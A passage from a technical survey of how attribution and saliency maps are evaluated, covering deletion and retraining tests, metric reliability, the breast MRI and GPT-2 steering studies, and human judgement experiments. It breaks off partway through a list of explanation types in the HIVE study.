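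The damage depends on the shape of what the test removes, so it may change the ranking of methods. Gradient maps are usually speckled, so deleting the pixels they highlight scatters black dots over the whole picture, while deletion based on a Grad-CAM map cuts out one smooth region. The scattered dots might lower the score faster even if none of them covered anything important. In the example above, the two variants of Integrated Gradients have much lower deletion scores than the two relatives of Grad-CAM. This is consistent with scattered changes doing more damage, though one picture isn't enough to establish that.

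In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues ran tests of this kind with black, white and two kinds of random replacement, and found that the choice of replacement colour also significantly affected the scores.

Some attribution methods, including occlusion, LIME and SHAP, have the same weakness as the test because they also feed the network altered inputs to find out what matters. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack by Slack and colleagues that exploits this. The attacked model discriminates on real data but not on the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP generate, so their explanations don't reveal the discrimination. A removal test could miss it for the same reason. More generally, if a method and a test both paint pixels grey, the method may do well partly because it has already measured the effect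 of greying pixels.

Nieradzik and colleagues propose changing the highlighted pixels in the direction that most damages the prediction, but by only 1 to 8 of the 255 brightness levels, so the picture stays close to the original. SmoothGrad did best of 16 methods on this test, over 15 combinations of dataset and network. But for changes this small, the expected damage at a pixel is roughly proportional to the size of its gradient, so the test is likely to favour methods based on gradients. It also measures which pixels an attacker could exploit, which may not be the pixels that supplied the evidence for the class.

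Researchers still use the ordinary deletion and insertion tests. In *SVD-Fusion CAM*, Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) report both for a new method related to Grad-CAM, while conceding that both use inputs the model has never seen. They also scramble the network's weights, and they measure how much the maps overlap with marked objects, which doesn't test faithfulness.

### Retraining after removal

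Hooker and colleagues introduced ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) in 2019 to deal with the unfamiliar inputs that removing pixels creates. An experimenter makes a map for every image in the dataset, removes the top-ranked pixels from each image (the top 30%, say), and trains a new network on what is left. Because the new network is trained on images with gaps, the gaps themselves should no longer disrupt its predictions. If its accuracy falls well below that of a network trained after random removal, the attribution method has found pixels that carried information about the label. Hooker and colleagues found that several attribution methods did little better than random rankings.

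ROAR evaluates a method on a dataset and can't score a single map, because the accuracy depends on thousands of maps together. It also takes a lot of compute, since testing ten methods at five levels of removal requires training fifty new networks, even without repeats. Sarpong and Commey consider it one of the more defensible measures, but note that researchers have used it only on a small scale for this reason.

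The new network can also learn to use evidence that the original network did not. If a watermark and a tumour both predict the label and the original network used only the watermark, a faithful map will highlight the watermark. After ROAR removes the watermark, the new network can learn to use the tumour instead, and if it remains accurate, ROAR gives the faithful map a bad score.

Removing features can also reveal the label. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods*, using the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They altered 70% of the pixels in two ways. One version covered a central circle, and the other covered the centre and a small area at the edge whose position depended on the class. Both removed most of the object, but the retrained networks reached accuracies of 0.66 and 0.88, respectively. The second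 network had learned to identify the class from the position of the covered area at the edge.

Li and colleagues planted this clue deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often real maps leave such clues. But they plausibly could. If a map outlines a boat precisely, removing the highlighted area leaves a boat-shaped hole, and a new network could learn to recognize boats by that shape. This problem could be worse for more precise maps.

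### Better filling and two separate scores

ROAD (Remove and Debias), which Rong and colleagues proposed in 2022, replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, so that the edges of the gap are harder to see and the mask reveals less information. The original network then classifies the filled-in image. Filling in each image requires solving a set of linear equations, which takes far less computation than training new networks, and the experimenter can run the test on a single map.

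The filled picture is closer to a photograph, but large gaps become smooth smears. Filling can also undo the removal. If a removed pixel has a brightness of 0.5 and its neighbours average 0.5, it gets its old value back apart from the noise. The pixel will then appear not to matter, even if the network relied on that patch of colour. A generative model could produce a more realistic filling, but Sarpong and Commey point out that someone must then check that model too.

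Li and colleagues object that all these tests, including ROAR and ROAD, look only at the order of the scores. They propose two measures that also use the values:

- **Soundness:** how far the features with high scores are truly predictive.
- **Completeness:** how far the map reveals all the predictive features. This is unrelated to the completeness of Integrated Gradients.

In the four-feature model, a map that highlights only the largest feature is sound but incomplete. If the model also had six useless features, a map that highlighted all ten would be complete but unsound. A single deletion score can fail to distinguish these two cases. The difference matters to users because an unsound map may lead a radiologist to examine healthy tissue, while an incomplete one may fail to show a watermark.

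The two measures can give conflicting results, so evaluators must decide which kind of error is worse. Both require altering features and observing the model's output, so the choice of replacement still matters.

### The breast MRI study

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, varied several of these choices on one medical network. They used 1,022 MRI scans from a public challenge, each showing a single breast and labelled "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant". They trained a vision transformer on 792 scans and kept 116 for testing. It was right 57% of the time.

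They tested seven attribution methods, most of them designed for transformers. Gradient Attention Rollout, for example, traces how attention combines the patches of a scan from layer to layer and uses gradients to make the result specific to one class.

Their first comparison was between four ways of removing a patch. Two painted it with a value far below or far above anything in the scans ("black" and "white"), and a third used the darkest value in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, left the image alone and blocked the transformer from using the patch. The table gives the area under the confidence curve for deletion, where lower is better:

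| Order of removal | Black | Darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | **0.346** | 0.327 | 0.342 | **0.336** |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | **0.323** | **0.332** | **0.336** |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the best method beat a random order by only 0.009, and HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. With attention masking, the best methods beat random by 0.176 and HiResCAM beat it by 0.095. An evaluator who used only black patches could have concluded that the maps were nearly worthless, even though attention masking would have shown that all of them carried information.

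Poolpol and colleagues emphasize that the ranking of methods depends on what replaces the removed features. The top two methods do swap places, but their scores never differ by more than 0.010 and their 95% confidence intervals always overlap, so this is weak evidence that their order changes. There is stronger evidence that the replacement changes the gap between the maps and a random order.

The researchers then used attention masking to vary three other choices:

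- **Deletion or insertion.** Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout tied on deletion at 0.336. On insertion, where higher is better, Grad-CAM led by 0.637 to 0.621.
- **The whole curve or its first 30%.** The early part of the curve covers the patches that a viewer would notice most. On deletion, Gradient Attention Rollout now led by 0.110 to 0.117, but on insertion Grad-CAM kept a small lead.
- **One class or all classes.** Some methods based only on attention produce the same map for every class. To compare them fairly with the others, the researchers averaged each class-specific method's maps over the three classes. Grad-CAM's deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, which moved it from joint first to last. The new winner was Grad-SAM with 0.403, just ahead of plain last-layer attention with 0.407.

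The last choice changed the conclusion most. Poolpol and colleagues infer that part of the advantage of class-specific methods comes from knowing which class to explain. That is plausible, but the averaged versions also use the absolute values of the gradients, which mixes evidence for a class with evidence against it. This may explain some of Grad-CAM's fall.

Some researchers prefer attention masking because it removes a patch completely without adding strange brightness values. It also shows larger differences between attribution methods, though a larger difference doesn't by itself make a test more accurate. If a transformer always received every patch during training, masking may still produce inputs unlike its training data. Attention masking also isn't available for older convolutional networks.

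In the malignant example shown, all the class-specific maps highlighted the lesion, even though the methods' average scores differed considerably. In scans without a lesion, the two leading methods had similar scores but visibly different maps. A doctor therefore couldn't have ranked the methods by looking at the maps.

The study covers only one task and one network. For deletion with attention masking, the paper gives the GMAR method 0.412 in one table and about 0.445 in another, without explaining the difference. The network's low accuracy is less of a problem, since a map can faithfully describe a poor model.

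### Steering features inside a language model

Experimenters can change features inside a language model instead of deleting words from the input. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, did this with GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that translates the activity in one of GPT-2's layers into 32,768 features, most of which are zero for any given sentence.

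Xie and Al-Moubayed trained a small classifier, called a probe, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using these features. SHAP and other methods then scored how much each feature mattered to the probe, averaged over 2,000 sentences. To check the scores, they increased one feature at a time inside GPT-2, a method they call steering, and measured how this changed the likelihood of "wonderful" relative to "awful" as the next word.

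They compared scores and effects in two ways. The importance correlation ignores signs and shows whether features with large scores have large effects. The direction correlation keeps the signs and shows whether features with positive scores push GPT-2 towards "wonderful". These are the rank correlations for the 116 features that passed their filter:

| Probe and method | Importance | Direction |
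|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, SHAP | 0.256* | −0.054 |
| Linear probe, the probe's own weights | 0.096 | 0.410* |
| Small neural probe, SHAP | 0.279* | −0.157 |
| Small neural probe, Integrated Gradients | 0.278* | −0.046 |
| Small neural probe, gradient times input | 0.197 | −0.031 |

Asterisks mark results that remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. SHAP gave some indication of which features had large effects, but not of whether they made the model more positive or more negative. On the neural probe, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input agreed with one another much better (0.42 to 0.80) than with the effects of steering, so agreement between methods is poor evidence that any of them has identified the features that drive the model's output.

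Even the importance result is fragile. When Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the test with ten random draws of 20 features, none of the 150 correlations was significant after correction across all the draws. But 20 features is a small sample for this test, and SHAP's average importance correlation on the linear probe was 0.264, almost the same as for all 116 features. This looks more like a weak relationship that small samples can't confirm than like no relationship.

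The study has a more basic limitation: the researchers deliberately used SHAP to explain the probe but steering to test GPT-2. SHAP is exact for a linear probe. It gives each feature the probe's weight times the difference between the feature's value and its average in a background sample. The low correlations on the linear probe therefore show that a correct explanation of the probe can be a poor guide to the language model.

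The direction result may also have a simple cause in how the SHAP scores are averaged. A feature's average linear SHAP score is its weight times the difference between its average value in the 2,000 sentences and its average value in 100 background sentences. Both samples come from the same collection of reviews, so the difference is mostly due to chance. If a feature has a weight of 2 and averages of 0.29 and 0.30, its score is −0.02, although raising it makes the probe more positive. The weights don't have this problem, which fits their direction correlation of 0.410. SHAP scores for individual sentences did better on direction than the averaged scores, but their correlations with the effects were only 0.09 to 0.14.

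In a separate test, Xie and Al-Moubayed added a short clause such as "it was wonderful" to neutral sentences, or deleted the only emotional word from other sentences. They checked whether SHAP ranked the changed features above the unchanged ones. It did so 79% of the time after an insertion but only 52% after a deletion, compared with 50% expected by chance. As with the missing watermarks in the planted-feature tests, the scores reflected the presence of a cue better than its absence.

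### Several measures with one name

The tests above are all meant to measure faithfulness, but Sarpong and Commey warn that researchers measure it in several ways that are not equivalent. Some measures remove the top features, some keep only those features, and some check whether the scores add up to the change in output. Integrated Gradients passes the last check automatically, even if its maps have other faults.

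Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, sort eight measures into three groups:

| What the measure tests | Examples |
|---|---|
| Whether the scores predict changes in the output | Infidelity, faithfulness correlation |
| Whether disturbing the highlighted features changes the output | AOPC, comprehensiveness |
| Whether the highlighted features are enough, or the others don't matter | Insertion, sufficiency |

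Comprehensiveness is the fall in output after removing a chosen set of top features, and sufficiency is the fall after keeping only that set. Infidelity compares the change that the map predicts with the change that occurs:

infidelity = average over changes I of (Σᵢ φᵢIᵢ − [S(x) − S(x − I)])²

Here φᵢ is the score of feature i, and Iᵢ is the amount by which the test lowers that feature. Lower infidelity is better.

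Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can each rank two explanations in the opposite order from the others. The four-feature model shows how this happens with infidelity and deletion. Suppose each feature has the value 1, and the test sets one randomly chosen feature to 0. The first map's scores are 8, 6, 4 and 2, which are in the right order but twice the true size. The second map's scores are 2.2, 2.4, 2.6 and 2.8, which reverse the right order.

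| Map | Deletion mean (lower is better) | Infidelity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 6, 4, 2 | 4.0 | 7.5 |
| 2.2, 2.4, 2.6, 2.8 | 6.0 | 1.8 |

The first map scores better on deletion, and the second scores better on infidelity. The first is better for finding the most important feature, while the second gives smaller squared errors when used to estimate the effect of removing a feature chosen at random.

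Shanklin and colleagues conclude that no single measure is correct, and that evaluators should justify their choice by what they use the explanation for. Their example is a rejected loan application. Lenders in the United States must state the main reasons for a refusal, and official guidance accepts, as one method, comparing the applicant with others who scored at or just above the passing mark. A lender therefore has a reason to replace an applicant's details with those of someone who was approved. It is much harder to find such a reason for blacking out part of a breast scan.

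Sarpong and Commey suggest that researchers disclose these choices in a ten-item checklist, which has three parts:

- **The question:** the model and the output it explains, what counts as a feature and how the software displays the scores, and the baseline.
- **The method:** what "absent" means, the path or sampling scheme, the mathematical properties the method has and lacks, and the size of any approximation error.
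- **The evidence:** the result of a test with random weights or shuffled labels, at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability, and the known failures that could apply.

The checklist would have made the breast MRI results much easier to interpret if four separate teams had each used a different replacement. But it lets researchers choose their own measure of faithfulness, so they could still report only the one that favours their method. Elsewhere in the survey, Sarpong and Commey advise researchers to use several measures and report where the measures disagree, which would make selective reporting harder.

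## Whether a quality score means anything for one map

An experimenter can average deletion scores over thousands of images to judge an attribution method, or compute the score for one image to judge one map. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) describes both uses. But Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues pointed out in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019) that researchers had reported only the averages, while people who base a decision on a single output need to judge the map for that output.

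A method can score better on average and still score worse on many images. Gevaert and colleagues used a range of quality metrics to score maps from DeepLIFT and from DeepSHAP, a slower method that averages DeepLIFT maps over several baselines. For most metrics, DeepSHAP scored better on 60% to 80% of ImageNet photographs. That is a good reason to prefer DeepSHAP as a method, but its map still scores lower on the other 20% to 40%. On MNIST, however, DeepLIFT scored better on most digits.

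### Images as raters

Tomsett and colleagues borrowed their approach from psychological testing, where a good test has to be valid (it measures what it is meant to) and reliable (it gives consistent results). They couldn't check validity, because that would require knowing the true map, so they checked reliability. A metric must be reliable to be valid, but reliability isn't enough, since a bathroom scale that always adds five kilos gives consistent but wrong readings.

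In psychology, several raters may give the same person a set of tests. In the analogy, the network is the person, the attribution methods are the tests, and each image is a rater. The metric does the marking, so every image produces a ranking of the methods. Krippendorff's alpha measures how well these rankings agree:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means that the methods rank in the same order on every image, 0 means that the rankings agree no more than expected by chance, and a negative value means that they disagree systematically.

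For rankings without ties, the disagreement about a method between two images is the squared difference between the method's ranks on those images. Suppose three methods rank in the order A, B, C on one image. The ranks from both images together are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3. Two of these drawn at random have an average squared difference of 1.6, which is Dₑ.

| Other image's ranking | Dₒ | α |
|---|---|---|
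| A, B, C | 0 | 1 |
| A, C, B | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| C, B, A | 2.67 | −0.67 |

Tomsett and colleagues note that alpha has no strict cut-off, but that researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable. With thousands of images, alpha almost equals the average rank correlation between two images' rankings.

### One network and 10,000 images

Tomsett and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel photographs in ten classes. They made attribution maps for all 10,000 test images with four methods: the absolute value of the gradient, gradient times input, DeepSHAP, and deep Taylor decomposition, which is related to LRP. They used an edge detector as a control.

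They scored the maps with AOPC, removing up to 100 pixels in order of importance, either from the top or from the bottom. They also used a metric called faithfulness, which changes one pixel at a time and correlates the fall in output with the pixel's score in the map. The replacement was either the dataset's average colour or random colours. These are the alphas, with 100 pixels removed for AOPC:

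| Metric | Average colour, with edge detector | Random colours, with edge detector | Average colour, without | Random colours, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC, most important first | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| AOPC, least important first | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Faithfulness | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The highest alpha in the experiment was 0.48, well below 0.65. That figure was partly due to the edge detector, which the metric consistently ranked low. When only the four real methods were compared, the highest alpha was 0.37. The average scores were very precise because there were so many images, but scores varied widely from image to image. Knowing which method is best on average therefore helps little in predicting which will have the best map for the next image.

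The metrics also favoured different methods. When the most important pixels were removed first, gradient times input or DeepSHAP scored best, depending on the replacement colour. When the least important were removed first, deep Taylor decomposition and the edge detector, a control that ignores the network, scored best, and gradient times input scored worst. Tomsett and colleagues suggest that maps full of edges do well on this second metric because they give low scores to large uniform areas, and painting those areas in the average colour removes little that the network needs.

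They then correlated the metrics with each other over all the images. Depending on the method, the correlation between faithfulness and AOPC ranged from 0.00 to 0.34 when the most important pixels were perturbed first, and from −0.22 to −0.09 when the least important were perturbed first. They concluded that the metrics don't measure the same thing. The weak correlations support this. But a low AOPC is good when the least important pixels are perturbed first, so if these are correlations of the raw scores, as they appear to be, the negative values indicate slight agreement.

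By the same reasoning, the correlations of 0.11 to 0.77 between the two versions of AOPC are a sign of conflict. A likely cause is that some images lose their class score easily no matter which pixels the experimenter removes, which raises both scores. Consistent with this, the AOPC scores of different methods rose and fell together from image to image, so a map's raw score depends partly on the image. The average correlations between methods were 0.47 to 0.67 when the most important pixels were removed first.

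Tomsett and colleagues stress that they tested one model on one task. Their results show only that metrics can be unreliable. The researchers advise users to repeat the checks on their own model and data.

The analogy with psychology has a weakness too. In psychology the raters all judge the same person, whereas each image is a different case. If occlusion really gives the best map for one photograph and DeepSHAP for another, even a perfect metric will have a low alpha. Methods of almost equal quality will also change rank from image to image. A low alpha therefore doesn't prove that the scores of single maps are wrong, but it does mean that a method's average score can't replace them.

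### Later reliability studies

Gevaert and colleagues extended the test to 14 methods and eight datasets, with 256 correctly classified images from each dataset. Alpha was again mostly low, although it was higher for small images of digits and clothes, and no metric was the most consistent on every dataset. Most metrics also correlated weakly with each other. On ImageNet, deletion scores with constant, blurred and random replacements agreed fairly well, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.87. For insertion, some of these correlations were as low as 0.54.

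They also scored the same maps 100 times with Sensitivity-n, a metric that removes random sets of pixels and checks whether the map's attributions predict the fall in the network's output. Because the sets are random, the same map gets a different score each time. On large photographs, the scores varied much less when the metric removed whole segments of the image instead of scattered pixels. Anyone who quotes such a score for one map should at least compute it more than once.

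Reliability also depends on the network. Gomez and Mouchère (2023), in *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*, computed alpha for 12 methods and eight metrics on five datasets. They then retrained their ResNet-50 networks on a mixture of ordinary and partly masked images, with a training objective that discourages overconfidence. On photographs of cars, alpha rose from 0.07 to 0.36 for one metric and fell from 0.61 to 0.50 for another. On average over all metrics and datasets, alpha rose by about 0.07.

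In one comparison of four methods on bird photographs, deletion ranked RISE first on about 60% of the images before the retraining and on more than 80% after it. This gain suggests that unfamiliar masked inputs cause some of the inconsistency. But retraining produces a new network, so a hospital can't use the more reliable score to check a map from the network it already uses.

Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, got better results with metrics based on mosaics of four photographs, two of which show the class in question. Their main metric, precision, is the share of positive attribution that falls on those two. These are the alphas for eight methods:

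| Photographs in the mosaics | ResNet-50 | VGG-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Cats and sports cars | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| All ImageNet classes | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Two similar breeds of mountain dog | 0.25 | 0.14 |

So the same metric can be reliable for one network and set of images and close to useless for another. It also can't score a map of an ordinary photograph, because it needs the mosaic.

Other metrics in the study use negative as well as positive attribution, but only four of the methods provide negative attribution. One of these metrics, sensitivity, is the share of the attribution on the right photographs that is positive. On the mountain dogs it reached an alpha of 0.98 with ResNet-50, even though the network could hardly tell the breeds apart. Sensitivity is probably consistent here without measuring how good a map is. One of the four methods, B-cos, produces almost no negative attribution,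 so its sensitivity is close to perfect whatever the image shows. The ranking may be so consistent because it reflects how each method uses negative numbers.

Shanklin and colleagues argue more generally that a reliable measurement may still measure the wrong thing. When the correct map isn't known, a conflict between a metric and another requirement can also be impossible to resolve. In *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026), the maps that satisfied a mathematical invariance condition scored lowest on the deletion metric. The paper doesn't conclude that the metric is at fault, because that would require independent evidence of what the correct maps are.

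*Unifying VXAI* (2025) found more than 400 metrics in 362 sources and reduced them to 41 types. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) proposes a standard form for describing each metric, with space for a stability analysis and correlations with related metrics. Tomsett and colleagues had recommended something similar in 2019.

### Two maps with the same score

Even a perfectly repeatable score is hard to interpret without knowing how other maps of the same image would score. Suppose one image has the four features from the earlier example, which add 4, 3, 2 and 1 to the output, and a second image has four features that add 2 each. A map of the first image ranks its features from largest to smallest, and a map of the second ranks its equal features in some order.

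| Contributions, in the map's order | Outputs during deletion | Deletion score | Score of the reversed map | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 10, 6, 3, 1, 0 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 8, 6, 4, 2, 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |

Both maps score 4.0. This is the best possible score for the uneven features, but any ranking of the equal features gets it. Reversing both rankings therefore worsens only the score for the uneven features.

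Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne (2025), in *Evaluate with the Inverse*, turned this comparison into the Quality Gap Estimate:

QGE = q(map) − q(reversed map)

q is any quality metric for which higher is better. The reversed map assigns the same scores in reverse rank order, so the feature that had the lowest score gets the highest. For deletion, where lower is better, the order of subtraction is swapped, as in the table. A positive gap is supposed to mean that the map is better than the average alternative, and a negative gap that it is worse.

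This is exactly right when the features don't interact. The deletion scores of a map and its reversal then add up to the full output, which is 10 for the uneven features. The average score over all orders is half of that, 5, and the gap between the two scores is twice the distance between the map's score and this average.

Interactions can upset the estimate. The earlier model that outputs 6 if feature A or B is present, and adds 4 if C is present, shows how:

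| Order | Deletion score | Score of the reversed order | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, A, B | 5.5 | 6.0 | 0.5 |
| A, B, C | 6.0 | 5.5 | −0.5 |
| A, C, B | 6.5 | 6.5 | 0 |

The average over all six orders is 6.0, so the order A, B, C is exactly average, but it has the lowest gap. The order A, C, B is among the worst, but it has a gap of zero because its reversal is equally bad.

### Scoring every possible order

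To find out how often such errors occur in trained networks, Eiras-Franco and colleagues scored every possible feature ranking for five inputs from each of two small tabular datasets. Avila has 10 features, which gives 10! = 3,628,800 rankings, and Glass has 9, which gives 362,880. Their metric kept the top-ranked features, set the rest to zero, and averaged the network's output over every possible number of kept features.

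The gap put 85% of pairs of maps in the same order as the original scores did on Avila, and about 87% on Glass. The usual alternative, subtracting the average score of some random maps, needed more than six random maps to match this result, while using the reversed map requires only one extra score.

The test is slightly unfair to random maps, which disturb the order only because each map is compared with a fresh random draw. If an experimenter scored one set of random maps and subtracted their average from every map's score, the order would not change. The advantage of the reversed map is that it places a map fairly accurately with very little computation.

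That advantage shrinks for large images. With ImageNet photographs divided into blocks of 32 × 32 pixels, the gap's rank correlation with the original scores was 0.11 to 0.15 higher than with one random map. With individual pixels, the improvement was only 0.02 to 0.04. The gap also helped very little with faithfulness correlation, because that metric often gives different scores for the same input, and the difference between two unstable scores is still unstable.

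A gap also has the units of the network's output. Doubling every contribution in the example doubles the gap from 2.0 to 4.0 without improving the ranking, so gaps from different images aren't directly comparable. A gap of zero can belong to a mediocre map of an image for which much better ones exist, or to an image for which no order beats any other, as with the four equal features. Eiras-Franco and colleagues suggest looking for a better map when the gap is close to zero, but a map that gives all four equal features the same score would already be entirely faithful, so there is no better one to find.

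### What a good score shows about one map

Someone judging a single map can practically make more than one comparison. They could score a few hundred random rankings of the same image and count how many the map beats. The map's position among them doesn't depend on the score's units, and the comparison also reveals the ambiguous case, in which all the random rankings get the same score. However, random rankings are easy to beat, as Eiras-Franco and colleagues acknowledge. An edge detector and maps from other methods are harder to beat, and a map that does worse than the edge detector gives its user little reason to trust its ranking.

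A map that beats all the alternatives has a meaningful score, because removing features in its order lowers this network's output for this image faster than the alternatives do. The result still depends on what replaces the removed features, since different replacements make different methods optimal. For example, *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that for a linear model in which removed features become zero, ranking the features by gradient times input gives the best possible deletion score.

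The test doesn't show whether the prediction is correct, because it never uses the true label. For example, VGG-16 misclassified an image of an octopus as an eel, and a map for "eel" could still score better than every alternative.

High scores may still go with correct predictions, because confident predictions tend to get a higher AOPC, since their class score has further to fall, and are often more likely to be correct. But in that case the useful information is the predicted probability, which the user already has without a map.

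## Studies of people judging predictions from maps

A map's deletion score doesn't show whether anyone can use the map. To find that out, researchers have set people three tasks:

- Rate the map, for instance for how good or trustworthy it looks.
- Predict what the model will output.
- Decide whether the model's prediction is correct.

People's ratings of maps measure how plausible the maps seem to them. Someone who can predict a model's output has learned something about the model, whether or not the model is right. Testing whether maps help people tell correct predictions from wrong ones requires asking them to judge whether each prediction is correct.

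### Rating maps

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (March 2026), Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi asked 65 graduate students with computer vision experience to rate gradient maps from three networks. One network had ordinary training, another had adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network, and the third combined adversarial training with a layer that blurs the network's internal grids. Without knowing which network a map came from, the students rated from 1 to 5 whether it gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification.

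| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough information | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 images altered to fool the network | 4.8% | 54.3% | 53.9% |
| ROAD score on CIFAR-10 (higher is better) | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

Trust rose by a full point even though the adversarially trained networks were wrong about twice as often on ordinary images. These networks resist attacks much better, so they may deserve more trust in that respect, but the students couldn't tell this from the maps. They commented on the maps' appearance, calling the first network's maps "too noisy" and saying they liked the blurred network's maps because they matched the object better. The study didn't compare the ratings for correct and wrong predictions.

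Ratings are imprecise even as a measure of plausibility. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations* (2021), Mohseni, Block and Ragan had ten people per image mark the areas that best represented a cat or dog, and combined the marks into a graded mask. Then 200 people rated Grad-CAM maps of these images from 1 to 10. The ratings correlated at 0.43 with the maps' similarity to the graded masks and at 0.27 with their similarity to the animals' outlines. Nobody rated any map below 3, even when it highlighted only one of several animals.

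The raters also rated LIME's blocky maps lower than Grad-CAM's smooth ones, and the maps' similarity to the masks didn't explain the difference. They penalized maps more for missing part of the animal than for highlighting the background. Someone looking for spurious features needs the opposite priority, because a highlighted background may be the only visible sign of one.

Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, found the same leniency and showed that judgements also depend on how the software draws a map. They showed Grad-CAM maps to 90 people as heatmaps, contour lines or plain cut-out masks. Each screen had nine versions of one map with different thresholds or colour ranges, and participants selected every version that captured the object. For one map of a polar bear, one participant accepted six of the heatmaps and another accepted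 three of the masks. The researchers first tried showing one version at a time, but the answers varied widely and depended strongly on the order of the maps. So people's judgements of a single map may be unstable even when they are asked only whether it covers the object.

### Naming the class behind a map

*Disentangling Hallucinations* (Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues, June 2026) combined ratings with a question that has a right answer. The study covered CLIP and SigLIP, which match images with text, and the image generator Stable Diffusion. In such models, a map for something that isn't in the picture often highlights something that is. For example, the map for "sheep" may highlight a dog.

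They trace this to the way the models represent words. Each word becomes a list of numbers, and related words have similar lists. If the map depends linearly on the list, then

map for "sheep" = s · (map for "dog") + remainder

where s is the similarity between the two words. Among the names of 1,000 ImageNet classes, the average similarity is 0.59 and no pair has a similarity of zero. If the remainder is small, the "sheep" map is a fainter copy of the "dog" map, and rescaling for display makes the two look alike. Bilgiç and colleagues propose removing the part that a word shares with related words before computing the map.

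They tested this with 200 participants, who each saw 30 maps and one more as an attention check. Participants said which of two objects in the picture the model was focusing on, or "none of them", and rated their confidence. After learning the answer, they rated how well the map had worked. The correction significantly improved accuracy, confidence and the ratings of the maps.

The gain in accuracy is better evidence than a rating, but it shows only that people could tell which word the researchers had used to make the map. Participants were not asked whether a prediction was correct. The final ratings are weaker still, because participants already knew whether they had guessed right. A map that is easier to read may also be no more faithful, since the corrected map explains an altered word while the model still uses the original. In a removal test that scored the images with the original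 words, the gap between insertion and deletion grew from 3.96 to 5.08 points for Grad-CAM but stayed at about 6.6 for LeGrad, a method designed for transformers.

### Predicting what the model will do

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed 14 photographs to 64 people with a technical background. For each photograph, participants predicted whether a VGG-16 network would detect a particular animal, which was a cat for half of the photographs and a horse for the rest. They also saw 12 similar training images with known outcomes: six correct detections, three missed animals and three false alarms. Half of the participants saw LRP maps of these 12 images as well. Nobody saw a map of the photograph they were judging, so the study tested what people can learn about a model from maps of other images with known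 outcomes.

Participants with maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those without. The difference was significant (p = 0.045) but amounts to less than one extra correct answer in 14. Half of the participants also saw the network's class scores for the example images, which made no significant difference. The network reported the animal in ten of the 14 photographs, including false alarms, so someone who answered "yes" every time would have scored 71%. Participants couldn't have known this, but their lower scores show how little they had learned about the network.

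They also overestimated the network, predicting that it would be right in 67.3% of cases when it was right in only 42.9%, or six of the 14 photographs. Across all participants, 79.4% of answers were right when the network had correctly detected the animal, 46.9% when it gave a false alarm and 36.7% when it missed the animal.

The paper's conclusion gives higher figures for the errors, 49.2% for false alarms and 43.8% for missed animals. These are probably the results for participants who saw maps, because together with 79.4% for correct detections they give an overall accuracy of 60.6%, almost exactly that group's result. If so, the maps helped mainly where the network was wrong, especially with missed animals. However, Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that their design doesn't support firm conclusions about separate outcomes.

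Maps changed what people noticed. Participants also listed features they thought the network was sensitive to. With maps, 83.9% of these were things a map can highlight, such as ears, legs or a saddle, compared with 54.6% without maps. The rest were general properties such as contrast or image quality. A network can depend on these too, but a map can't highlight them, and Alqaraawi and colleagues suspect that maps may distract people from them.

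Maps have been more useful when a model has one simple, visible fault. Alqaraawi and colleagues describe an experiment in which the inventors of LIME trained a classifier to separate wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. People trusted the classifier less after seeing the maps. They needed no special knowledge to see that something was wrong, as with the network that relied on backgrounds in the tests with planted defects.

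### Judging a prediction from one map

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, asked people to judge the predictions themselves. They ran 19 online studies with 50 participants each and tested four kinds of explanation:

- **Grad-CAM** maps of an ordinary network.
- **BagNet**, a network that adds up evidence from small patches of the image, so that its maps show exactly how it reached its score.
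- **ProtoPNet**, a network that compares parts of the image with patches of training images, called prototypes.
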